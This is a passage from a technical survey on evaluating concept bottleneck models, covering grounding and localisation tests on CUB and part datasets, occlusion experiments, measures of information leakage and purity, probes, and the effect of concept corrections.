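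The attribution method alone can reverse the result. On CUB, Grad-CAM places most of the attribution outside the bird for all six trained models, while Guided Grad-CAM places most of it inside for the same models. Guided Grad-CAM emphasises sharp edges, and a bird in focus has more of these than a blurred background, which may explain part of its higher scores.

The methods don't agree on which model is best grounded either. MCBM ranks last of the six models on CUB under Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, but joint first under Input×Gradient. Alshami and colleagues measured this agreement with rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient was −0.03 on CUB, 0.54 on PartImageNet and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. These figures are uncertain because they cover only six models, but a claim that one CBM is better grounded than another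 shouldn't rest on EPG from a single method.

CBM-Bench also measures whether a concept's map highlights similar-looking things in different images. For each image, Alshami and colleagues average the features of another vision network, DINOv2, giving more weight to the highlighted areas, and compare these averages between images. The similarities were 46 to 52 percent on CUB and 34 to 40 percent on Pascal-Part. This check needs no part outlines, but a model can score well by always highlighting the whole animal.

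### Whether the strongest response lies near the part

CUB marks each part with a single point, so a test on CUB can check whether the peak of a map falls near the right point. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned this check into a concept trustworthiness score in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compute a map for each concept and compare its most important region with the annotated part. If the model has no maps of its own, they use an attribution method such as Grad-CAM. The score is the share of images containing a concept in which the region matches the part, averaged over all concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard CBMs failed this test with all eight image networks that Huang and colleagues tried.

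In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the score to twelve existing CBMs built on the same CLIP network. The results ranged from 22.4 to 56.2 percent on CUB and from 36.0 to 59.5 percent on Pascal-Part. This version counts a success whenever a 90-by-90-pixel window around the peak touches the part. The window covers about 16 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image, more than the average CUB bird covers. A window placed at random would contain a given point roughly one time in six, so 22.4 percent is not far above chance. In one of their examples, a peak on the chin counts as a success for lipstick. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on how often the peak lies on the part itself.

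Even so, the score can differ greatly between models with similar concept accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained one model on CUB with and without region labels (a later section covers this kind of training). The two versions ranked images by concept about equally well, with a mean average precision of 32.0 and 32.8 percent, but their trustworthiness scores were 98.4 percent with region labels and 17.8 percent without.

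A stricter measure is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which counts a success only if the peak is within a fixed distance of the annotated point:

PCK@0.15 = share of cases in which (distance from peak to point) / 224 is below 0.15

The images are 224 pixels wide, so the peak has to be within about 34 pixels. Saralajew and colleagues used PCK in their audit of CUB, applying it to the small-patch model from the previous section. That model's image network, BagNet-33, computes every feature from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The model scores a concept in every patch and keeps the highest value, so the source of each score is known exactly and the test doesn't need an attribution map.

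BagNet-33 avoids one of the main objections to the other localisation tests, which is that the feature at one grid position in an ordinary deep network can carry information from most of the image. A heatmap may therefore peak on the wing because the network stores information about the head there. In BagNet-33, a score from a patch on the head can't depend on a wing outside that patch.

### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

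Saralajew and colleagues trained the small-patch model once on class-level labels and once on instance-level labels, which annotators gave to each photograph. They gave it no part locations in either case. They tested it only where the part was visible, the annotator was fairly certain, and the model had correctly predicted the concept as present. That left about 68,000 image-concept pairs for the class-level version and 77,000 for the instance-level version. The table shows PCK@0.15 by body region.

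| Region | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. This is because any patch that identifies the species also predicts all of its concept labels, and on CUB the head identifies species well. A patch showing a red-bellied woodpecker's head therefore predicts "striped back" as well as the back itself does, and the head may be easier to recognise.

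Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut, because two photographs with the same head can now have different labels for the back. The ratio of the head figure to the body figure fell from 4.4 to 1.3. Furby and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, had already warned against blaming CBMs in general for poor grounding until they had been tested on datasets with instance-level concepts. The audit's results for the body and the wing support this warning.

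Tails and legs still score poorly with both kinds of label. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 percent of the image, so a peak at a random position would score about 0.07, or somewhat less for a part near the edge. The tail score for instance-level labels is about that high, and the leg scores are lower. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small size of these parts, their position at the edge of the bird, and the coarse grid of patches.

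Across all regions, PCK rose only from 0.42 to 0.48, because a loss on the head partly offset the gain on the body. Another comparison used pairs of concepts with the same descriptor on different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow wing. The peak was closer to its own part than to the other one in 51.9 percent of cases with class-level labels and 56.9 percent with instance-level labels, where chance is 50 percent. Instance-level labels evidently help the model find the right general area but do little to help it separate neighbouring parts.

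The distance limit may also favour the head, whose annotated points lie close together. A peak can be on a bird's back and still be more than 34 pixels from the point that marks it. But this can't explain the difference between the two columns, since the same limit applied to both versions. The results are for a model built for this purpose. Saralajew and colleagues left out the ordinary CBM and the CEM because neither has comparable maps. Those models train on the same class-level labels, so their training also favours using the head, and they can combine evidence from the whole image.

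### Hiding the part

Covering parts of the image is a more direct test, and it works on any model. If a "tail colour" score depends on the tail, it should change when someone covers the tail but not when they cover the beak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used this as one of three tests of what they call locality. A model respects locality if each concept score depends only on the smallest region that is enough to determine the concept.

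The test on CUB blacked out a disc around the centre of a part, except for any pixels closer to another part. It then measured how much concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed on average when the disc covered the concept's own part and when it covered an unrelated one.

| Model on CUB | Own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
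| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The label-free CBM takes its concepts from a language model, and ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution. Covering a part changed the CEM and ProbCBM scores by at most 3.5 points out of 100. The plain CBM's scores changed more, but covering the wrong part changed them almost as much as covering the right one.

The averages include absent concepts, and covering the wing of a bird without red wings shouldn't change its "red wing" score much. Small numbers in the first column are therefore weaker evidence against the models than they seem. But if one label in five is "present" and covering the relevant part removes a grounded model's evidence for the concept, its scores should still change by about 0.2 on average, and by close to zero when unrelated parts are covered. None of the four models comes close to that pattern.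 On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which the concepts are whole objects, the plain CBM did somewhat better, with changes of 0.144 and 0.095.

One of the other two tests by Raman and colleagues compares photographs that share a concept label and measures the largest difference in that concept's score. The differences shrank when the training set contained more combinations of concepts, which is consistent with models using one concept as a cue for another when the two always occur together.

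In the third, adversarial test, an algorithm searches for the change outside the concept's region that moves the score the most. Raman and colleagues ran it on simple images of squares and triangles, in which the shape at one position gives no information about the shape at another. A seven-layer CBM with perfect accuracy got the worst possible result, 1.0, meaning that changes elsewhere could completely reverse its concept scores. Yet the same model did very well when they covered the shapes. Covering the right shape changed its scores by 0.50, as expected when a model has no information left, while covering the others changed them by 0.05. A CEM had a better adversarial result, 0.72, but covering the right and wrong shapes changed its scores almost equally, by 0.38 and 0.36.

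The adversarial test and the masking test thus rank the two models in opposite orders. An adversarial search finds patterns that never occur in photographs, so it tests resistance to tampering more than it tests what a model uses on ordinary images. The masking result is more relevant for judging whether a displayed concept score measures the concept it is named after.

### Occlusion in the 2026 audit

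Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test, but they used blur instead of black discs and tested only concepts that were present. For each concept, they blurred the corresponding part, a random area, and an unrelated part, and compared how much the concept's score dropped. Both models had been trained on class-level labels.

| | Small-patch model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
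| Drop when the concept's part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| How much larger than for a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| How much larger than for an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two drops are on different scales, and Saralajew and colleagues advise against comparing them directly. The CEM's scores are probabilities, which can stay close to 1 even when the evidence for them weakens a lot. Comparing drops within each model is safer. Blurring an unrelated part lowered the CEM's score by 0.031, nearly as much as the 0.034 for the right part. The small-patch model's score dropped by 0.284 for an unrelated part and 0.437 for the right part.

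The small-patch model's larger average drop combines a drop of 0.755 for head concepts with one of only 0.135 for the others, a difference that the average alone would hide. We would expect this pattern from a model that scores most concepts from the head, so the larger average doesn't mean that the model's concepts are well grounded.

Blurring a part changed the CEM's predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, while the displayed concept scores hardly changed. A user comparing the scores before and after wouldn't learn why the prediction had changed. The CEM also passes its classifier a vector for each concept, and the next section examines what information those vectors contain.

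### Do unnatural images explain the results?

Blurred patches and black discs don't occur in bird photographs, so a network may react to the damage itself. Alshami and colleagues left masking tests out of their grounding measures because of such artefacts. Researchers usually control for this by also damaging another area of the same photograph and counting only the difference in effect. If they choose that area at random, it may land on the sky, where damage has little effect, and any part of the bird would then look important by comparison. Yan and colleagues therefore use other parts of the same object that are as close as possible in size, and copies of the mask shifted to elsewhere on the object. They also divide the drop in each score by that score's standard deviation across the test set, which makes models with different scales easier to compare.

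The colour of the mask could also matter, but Raman and colleagues confirmed their results using an average colour instead of black. Strange images would tend to change scores that should stay the same, but they don't readily explain why a CEM's score for the tail barely changes when the tail is removed. Saturated probabilities could more plausibly hide a real dependence on the tail, and one can check for this by measuring the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities.

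Attribution maps do not require damaged images, but they may not be faithful to the model, as the disagreement between methods in CBM-Bench shows. Localisation scores may also not match people's judgements of an explanation well, which the section on asking people discusses. The evidence for poor grounding on CUB is convincing mainly because the small-patch test uses neither heatmaps nor damaged images and still finds that concept scores for other parts depend on the bird's head.

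### When inferring a hidden part is reasonable

A birdwatcher who sees only the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, with the rest hidden by a trunk, knows that its back is barred. It seems unfair to fault a model for making the same inference, especially when training on class-level labels rewards it.

Such inference can also be very accurate. Raman and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a model that predicts one concept purely from others. Suppose there are s cues, each of which is present in at least a share β of images and, when present, gives the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. The error can then be as low as

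α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no cue is present, if the cues occur independently. With five cues that are each present half the time and 95 percent reliable, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8 percent. A model could therefore label the back correctly about 92 percent of the time without using any of its pixels.

Raman and colleagues object that a concept score inferred from another part of the image no longer separates the concept from the class. If a model infers a striped back from a woodpecker's head, then the explanation "it is a woodpecker because its back is striped" is circular and tells the user nothing beyond what the model inferred from the head. The model is also more likely to fail on an unusual bird. Saralajew and colleagues raise a practical problem with correcting such scores. If the classifier has learned to treat the "striped back" score as evidence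 from the head, a person who corrects the score after looking at the back unintentionally changes the classifier's evidence about the head.

How serious this is depends on what the user takes the score to mean. An inferred score can be a good estimate of whether the bird has a striped back, but it is wrong as a report of what is visible in the photograph. A radiologist reading a concept score next to an x-ray would probably take it as a report of what the x-ray shows. Models could avoid the confusion by marking a part as not visible, as CUB's annotators could, but the usual yes-or-no concept labels don't allow that.

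Changing a part can distinguish sensible inference from a failure to use the part at all, whereas hiding it leaves the score high in both cases. A birdwatcher who expects a blue crown and sees a yellow one reports yellow, so context should matter only while the part is hidden. On SUB, the crown is in plain view, yet the CUB models still predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. Their insensitivity to masks is therefore hard to defend as the kind of inference that people make.

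## Testing what else a concept score carries

The blurring test suggested that a CEM's classifier uses information missing from the displayed concept scores, presumably from the vectors behind them. A single score can also carry information beyond its concept.

Suppose a model has to tell four species apart, and two of them have red wings. Its "red wing" score is 0.95 for species A, 0.85 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. With a threshold of 0.5, all four predictions are correct, so the concept accuracy is 100 percent. But even a linear classifier could identify all four species from the exact value of this one score. A user would probably read 0.85 as slightly weaker evidence of a red wing than 0.95, when the model is using it as a code for species B.

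This is called leakage. Saralajew and colleagues trace its discovery to Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022), who showed that soft concept scores can carry class information that hard ones cannot. Joint training encourages leakage because small shifts in a score can reduce the species error without pushing the score across the threshold.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a toy task with two concepts, where the class is "yes" if at least one concept is present. In a hard CBM, most scores for the first concept were close to 0 or 1. In a soft CBM with equal weight on concepts and class, the scores also varied with the second concept and the class, although concept accuracy was essentially the same. Cutting the weight on concepts to 0.01 made the distribution of the scores look more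 like the class's than the concept's.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. They compare what the score reveals about the class with what the true concept label reveals:

leakage = max(0, [I(score, class) − I(label, class)] / H(class))

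H(class) is the entropy of the class, the uncertainty about it before anything is known about the image. With 200 equally likely species, it is log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. If "red wing" is true of exactly half the species, the label cuts the candidates from 200 to 100 and so carries 1 bit. A score that separates the species into four equal groups leaves 50 candidates and carries 2 bits, so its leakage is (2 − 1) / 7.64, or about 0.13. A score that identified the species would have a leakage of 0.87.

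If the score carries less information about the class than the concept's label does, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the formula returns zero. A model's result is usually the average over its concepts, and even a small average can matter. On CUB, an average of 0.01 would mean 0.076 extra bits per score. If the extra bits in the 112 scores didn't overlap, they would add up to 8.6 bits, more than enough to identify the species.

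Parisini and colleagues also define interconcept leakage, which is how much more information two concept scores share than the labels for those concepts do. A "striped back" score that also encodes whether the head is red would have this kind of leakage.

To check the measures, Parisini and colleagues looked for models that differ in leakage but not in accuracy. Two soft CBMs trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes both had a concept accuracy of 100 percent. The researchers replaced each model's scores with the true concepts and compared the resulting class accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. One model matched that classifier. The other, trained with a tenth as much weight on concepts, did 67 percentage points worse, so its classifier must have relied on something in the scores that the true concepts lacked. Across eight datasets, the correlation between class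 leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and on CUB it was 0.72.

This validation assumes that the response to corrections is a good standard. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead generates data with a known amount of leakage. The class depends on the true concepts and a separate leakage term, and the researchers can vary how much information from the input enters each.

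The formula also assumes that a yes-or-no label captures all the information in the concept. If some species have crimson wings and others have pink, a score that accurately tracks redness will contain more information about the species than the label does. The formula counts this extra information as leakage, even though the score could meet Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment. A small positive value is therefore ambiguous unless one knows how coarse the labels are.

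Leakage is also harder to measure in CEMs, because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. One can't simply subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no label from the estimate for a 16-number vector. Parisini and colleagues instead compared CEMs with one another. As they strengthened the concept training, leakage fell in the displayed scores, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. Low leakage in a CEM's displayed scores is therefore little reassurance, because the classifier uses the vectors.

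### Whether each concept has a score of its own

Concept purity is the degree to which each human concept is captured by one predicted concept and no other. Alshami and colleagues compute it in CBM-Bench from the variation of information (VI), which is the uncertainty that remains about the label C when one knows the prediction Ĉ, plus the uncertainty that remains about Ĉ when one knows C:

VI = H(C | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | C)

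agreement = 1 / (1 + VI)

purity = average over concepts of (best agreement − second-best agreement)

If a concept is present in half the images, a perfect prediction of it has a VI of 0 and an agreement of 1. A prediction of an unrelated concept, also present in half the images, leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in each direction, so its agreement is 1/3. If no prediction of another concept has a higher agreement, the purity is 0.67, even though the model is perfect.

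The same calculation gives only 0.43 for two unrelated concepts that each appear in 7.5 percent of images, the average for a part in PartImageNet. The score falls further when concepts occur together. In Pascal-Part, the left eye is visible in 932 training images and the right eye in 933. If these are mostly the same images, even a perfect model would have a purity near zero for both eyes. Alshami and colleagues found lower purity on the two part datasets than on CUB and attribute this to part annotations being harder to recover exclusively, but some of the drop probably comes from the formula. Purity is best suited to comparing models on the same dataset.

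The oracle impurity score, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and co-authors introduced in 2023, accounts for concepts that naturally occur together. As Parisini and colleagues describe it, one trains a small neural network for every pair of concepts to predict the true label of one from the learned score of the other, then trains another to predict it from the other's true label, and compares the results. If the true "striped back" label predicts "red head" with an AUC of 0.6 and the learned "striped back" score predicts it with an AUC of 0.9, the difference of 0.3 counts as impurity. The oracle impurity score combines the differences for all pairs into one number between 0 and 1.

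The niche impurity score, from the same 2023 work, tests for information spread over several scores. It measures how well a group of scores can predict a concept whose own score is not in the group. Ten scores might each carry almost no information about the red head but still predict it when combined, which a test of pairs would miss.

Parisini and colleagues, who proposed their own measures as replacements, found problems with both impurity scores. The oracle score was clearly above zero for hard CBMs, which they consider free of leakage, and varied a lot when they recomputed it for the same model. The positive values may arise because the formula squares the differences, so random errors in the small networks add up instead of cancelling out. The niche score was very high for hard CBMs and tended to be higher for models with less leakage. Neither score directly measures information about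 the class.

None of these measures would catch the main failure that earlier tests found on CUB. A model that recognises the species and outputs that species' standard list of concepts reproduces the class-level labels exactly, so its leakage is zero and its purity is as high as the labels allow. These measures can show that a score carries more information than its label, but they can't show that the score stands for the species when the label does too.

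### Recovering the species from the scores

A probe is a simple classifier trained on part of a finished model to find out what information that part contains. Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to name the species from a model's concept scores, from the same scores converted to "present" or "absent", and, for the CEM, from its internal vectors. The table gives the percentage of CUB test photographs whose species each method named correctly.

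| | CEM, class-level labels | CEM, instance-level labels | CBM, class-level labels | CBM, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 76.9 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 58.2 |
| Probe on concept scores | 69.7 | 52.2 | 69.0 | 57.2 |
| Probe on present/absent scores | 69.5 | 38.8 | 68.5 | 52.1 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 75.0 | 68.6 | – | – |

The CEM's accuracy exceeds what its displayed scores can account for by 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with instance-level labels. The probes on its internal vectors come within two points of the model's accuracy, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors.

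The CBM also beats its probe, by 3.6 and 1.0 points. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that information may be bypassing the concepts, but they also note that the CBM's classifier was trained together with the image network and the probe was not. The difference in training is the more plausible explanation, since a plain CBM's classifier receives only the concept scores. The CBM's gap then gives a rough idea of how far a probe can fall short without any bypass. By that standard, the difference in training could account for about half of the CEM's 7.2-point gap, but the 15.3-point gap is far too large to explain this way.

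With instance-level labels, converting the scores to "present" or "absent" lowers the performance of the CEM's probe by 13.5 points and the CBM's by 5.1. The exact values evidently help identify the species, as in the red-wing example. Some of the extra information they carry could be legitimate detail about the named concepts.

With class-level labels, the conversion lowers accuracy by less than one point. Hard scores therefore offer no protection on CUB, where each species has its own combination of 112 labels, so a list of yes-or-no answers can identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues showed this without a probe by converting the CEM's scores to "present" or "absent" and choosing the species whose standard list differed in the fewest places. This gave the right species for 70.5 percent of photographs. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in only four of the 112 places.

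### Shrinking the visible patch

To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained a series of models using only class-level concept labels, with no species loss. The models used different image networks, which limit how much of the photograph can influence each feature. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the species from each model's finished scores.

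| Image network | Area behind each feature | Species accuracy of the probe | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores comes from beyond a local patch. They treat the 43 percent for BagNet-33 as roughly equal to the 37.5 percent that a classifier reached on the annotators' labels. But the match is loose, because the BagNet-33 model trained on instance-level labels, which is the closer comparison, reached only 25 percent.

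The smaller patches also made the concepts less accurate. A patch nine pixels wide is too small to show the shape of a wing, and BagNet-9's 76.2 percent accuracy is lower than a model would get by always answering "absent". So some of the lost species information must be about the concepts themselves. The image networks may also differ in other ways, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the series as an exact breakdown of causes. The drop from 72 to 43 percent is the most informative step, since concept accuracy fell by only five points. But BagNet-33 still scored many body concepts from the head, so having less species information doesn't make a score well grounded.

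Training a model jointly on species and concepts adds information to the concept scores but makes them less accurate at predicting the concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the BagNet-33 model this way, the probe's accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

The length of the network's feature vector may also carry information. A standard CBM computes a concept score by multiplying the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A long feature vector can push many concept scores to extremes at once. In a separate experiment, Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths so that only the angle could vary. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. They interpret this as evidence that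 length carries species information, though restricting the scores to a narrow range may also have made the classifier harder to train.

### Hard and soft bottlenecks compared

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in the three hard models on any of the three datasets, and consistently more in the soft models. The hard models also had higher purity. The soft models leaked more on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB. On PartImageNet, they almost certainly relied on leakage, because they classified far more images correctly than the true part labels alone allow.

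Alshami and colleagues also varied the weight on concept training from 0.001 to 1. More weight steadily reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on CUB. In Parisini and colleagues' own soft models, leakage fell with more weight but never reached zero, and weights above about 10 often harmed training.

Another CBM-Bench test removes concepts from the classifier's input one at a time, starting with those that most affect the correct class. If a model depends on a few concepts, its accuracy should drop quickly. On CUB, class accuracy averaged over the whole sequence was about 47 percent for the CEM and between 7 and 11 percent for the other five models. Each of the CEM's vectors probably carries a good deal of information about the species, so the remaining ones can make up for those removed. Redundant concepts can't explain the difference, since all six models use the same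 112. A list of the CEM's most important concepts may therefore give little information about what its prediction depends on.

The hard models had low leakage on CUB, but yes-or-no answers can still identify the species, as shown earlier. Thresholding removes the extra information in the exact values but keeps any information in the pattern of answers. On SUB, the same hard models detected the new attribute in only about a third of the images and still reported the old one in about half.

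### Is leakage harmful when concepts are missing?

A concept set is incomplete when it doesn't contain enough information to determine the class. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the class depended on the concepts in a way a linear classifier couldn't represent. Designers often choose a linear classifier because its weights are easy to read, but a classifier that is too simple for the task may make the concept scores harder to interpret.

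Parisini and colleagues consider leakage dangerous. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model might encode it in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread. They conclude that if no further concepts are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model.

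Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues the opposite, despite having co-created the impurity scores. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and people will not accept a model that is much less accurate. Some leakage is therefore necessary, and researchers should try to control it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation can be split into a part that corrections change and a remainder, R, such that two conditions hold:

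- The remainder supplies what the concepts lack. In symbols, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where Y is the class, X the image and C the true concepts.
- The part that corrections change adds as much information about the class as the true concept would, given everything else.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that penalises any species error remaining when the true concepts replace the predicted ones during training. The classifier thus learns to use the concepts as given and to take from the remainder only what they lack.

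The main experiment used only 22 concepts on CUB. A leaky model, which passed these 22 scores and 500 unlabelled numbers to its classifier, named the right species 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained CBM without the extra numbers. The AUC for the concepts was almost the same, at 93.7 and 93.9 percent, and the leaky model responded well to corrections. Similar models trained without the extra loss term hardly responded to corrections.

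Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two non-leaky CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss term, the average was only 2.0. On this evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

But the largest weights don't show how much the other inputs contribute. Hundreds of small weights can add up, and a gain of 26 points in accuracy suggests that they do. A user who saw the top five concepts would understand reasonably well how the model uses its concepts but wouldn't know how much of the prediction came from elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that incomplete concepts can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. The second point is doubtful, because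 a hard model's prediction follows entirely from the displayed concepts, even when it is wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about leakage and interpretability cannot be falsified without an agreed definition of interpretability. Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment sets a standard for individual scores. A "red wing" score that also encodes the species fails this standard, but a separate set of 500 unlabelled numbers need not affect whether the score is aligned.

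This distinction resolves much of the dispute. In the biopsy example, the harm comes from hiding information about the cancer's spread inside the tumour-grade score. If that information were in a separate, visible input, the doctor could correct the grade without altering the information about spread, and would know that the concepts weren't the whole explanation. Leakage inside a named score is much harder to defend than a separate input. CEMs are a difficult case because each vector mixes the concept with whatever else helps the classifier. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want its source identified before anyone credits a model's accuracy to its concepts.

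### What a correction shows

Koh and colleagues presented interventions as a practical benefit of CBMs, but interventions also test whether the classifier uses concepts as a person would. If it does, replacing wrong concept scores with the correct values should improve its predictions.

A successful correction shows that the classifier responds to the concept in a useful direction. It doesn't show how the model arrived at its own score, because the correction overwrites that score. A model that based its "striped back" score entirely on the bird's head would still pass this test if its classifier used the corrected value well.

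On CUB, correcting concepts can also improve accuracy too easily. If the corrections come from the class-level labels, correcting all 112 concepts gives the model the species' own list. Parisini and colleagues trained a classifier on the true CUB concepts, and it was right every time. An improvement after many corrections may therefore only show that the classifier can identify a species from its list.

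A drop in accuracy after correct interventions is stronger evidence of leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard it as a sure sign, since the classifier must have relied on information that the true concepts don't provide. They add that good intervention results don't rule leakage out, especially in CEMs, which sometimes respond better to corrections when they have more leakage.

For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the image, and passes on a mixture of the two. A correction selects one of them. Because training usually includes random corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the class into whichever vector is right for the image. Selecting the right vector then improves the prediction partly because it carries this extra class information, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues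 call this alignment leakage, and found it in CEMs trained on CUB and on a toy dataset but not on three other datasets.

Alshami and colleagues try to estimate how reliable corrections will be without making any. Their intervention risk adds up three of the CBM-Bench measures:

risk = leakage + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

EPG is the share of a concept's heatmap that falls on the correct region. Soft models generally had a higher risk than hard models, but often better class accuracy.

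Alshami and colleagues weight the terms equally because each lies between 0 and 1, but the terms don't vary equally in practice. On Pascal-Part, the models' Grad-CAM scores range only from 0.06 to 0.07, so the EPG term adds about 0.93 to every model's risk and hardly affects the ranking. On CUB, the scores range from 0.26 to 0.40, and the term matters much more.

Equal weights also treat the same amount of different faults as equally bad. Suppose two models have the same purity, but one has an EPG of 0.40 and a leakage of 0.13, while the other has an EPG of 0.26 and no leakage. In the earlier example, a leakage of 0.13 meant that every score carried a whole extra bit of information about the species. Leaving out purity, the two models' risks are 0.73 and 0.74, so they look about equally safe. If leakage counted double, the risks would be 0.86 and 0.74. Alshami and colleagues describe the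 sum as a heuristic that doesn't replace its components, and suggest that users with particular needs set their own weights before testing. The three separate numbers are more useful for judging a model.

### Corrections when the concepts and the rule are known

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the labels or a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues remove this uncertainty by using pictures of robots, where a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. An ordinary network without concepts classified 88 percent of the robots correctly.

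When Skirzyński and colleagues gave a CBM the seven concepts in the rule, it was right 84.5 percent of the time on its own and 92.0 percent with every concept corrected. They then replaced the concept of a pointy or flat foot with six specific foot shapes, as annotators might have done if they had seen only those six. The test set also included four other shapes. The CBM's accuracy fell to 77.6 percent on its own and 85.7 percent with every concept corrected, still below the ordinary network. For robots with one of the new foot shapes, all six foot concepts were correctly "absent", so the concepts didn't show whether the foot was pointy. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 77 percent of these robots and 92 percent of the others.

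Leakage could have filled this gap, and the CEM's vectors did contain the necessary information. A probe trained on robots with the new shapes predicted from these vectors with 99 percent accuracy whether a foot was pointy. But probes trained on the familiar shapes were only 30 to 90 percent accurate on the new ones. The CEM's classifier had also been trained only on familiar shapes, and even with perfect corrections the CEM did not outperform the ordinary network. This limits the case for benign leakage, because extra information helps only if the classifier can use it on unfamiliar images.

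Skirzyński and colleagues also tested concepts from automated pipelines, such as lists written by a language model or labels assigned by CLIP. Correcting these concepts usually made the models less accurate. With CLIP's labels, a CBM's accuracy fell from 71.9 percent to 53.6 percent after they corrected every concept. To find out why, they replaced each of the models' own scores with 1 if it was above 0.5 and with 0 otherwise. This didn't change which concepts counted as present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had been using information in the exact scores.

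This check is easy to repeat on other models because it needs no concept labels. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since a classifier trained on continuous scores may also handle exact zeros and ones badly. Retraining a probe on the converted scores, as in the CUB audit, avoids that problem.

Corrections can also help little for reasons other than leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, which each got about 80 percent of the concepts right. With the rule's own concepts and those based on the six foot shapes, the expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the improvement possible with perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11 percent. The expert's errors were spread evenly, but many of the language model's errors were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

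In another experiment, the classifier could not give knees a negative weight, although the true rule requires one. This made the CBM more accurate before corrections, because its image network detected knees only at chance level and the classifier now ignored them. But correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction. The restricted weight on knees caused this smaller improvement, though a tester who saw only the improvement might have blamed the concept scores.

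The Sudoku test showed a similar problem. The models could defer uncertain boards to a person, who verified some or all of the 27 checks that served as concepts. A single failed check makes a board invalid, so verifying all of them should settle every case. Yet in three of the four designs, the classifiers remained uncertain about 38 to 49 percent of the deferred boards even with all 27 concepts correct. Most of these were invalid boards with only a few failed checks.

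## Testing whether a prototype stays on one object part

When there are no concept labels to compare a prototype's score with, a tester can check which part of each image best matches the prototype. If a prototype represents a woodpecker's head, the best match should be on the head in every photograph of that woodpecker.

Chen and colleagues claimed that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning, and they supported this claim with selected examples. ProtoPNet's training doesn't guarantee a shared meaning, because a prototype can match the head in some photographs and the wing in others if the network gives both regions similar feature vectors.

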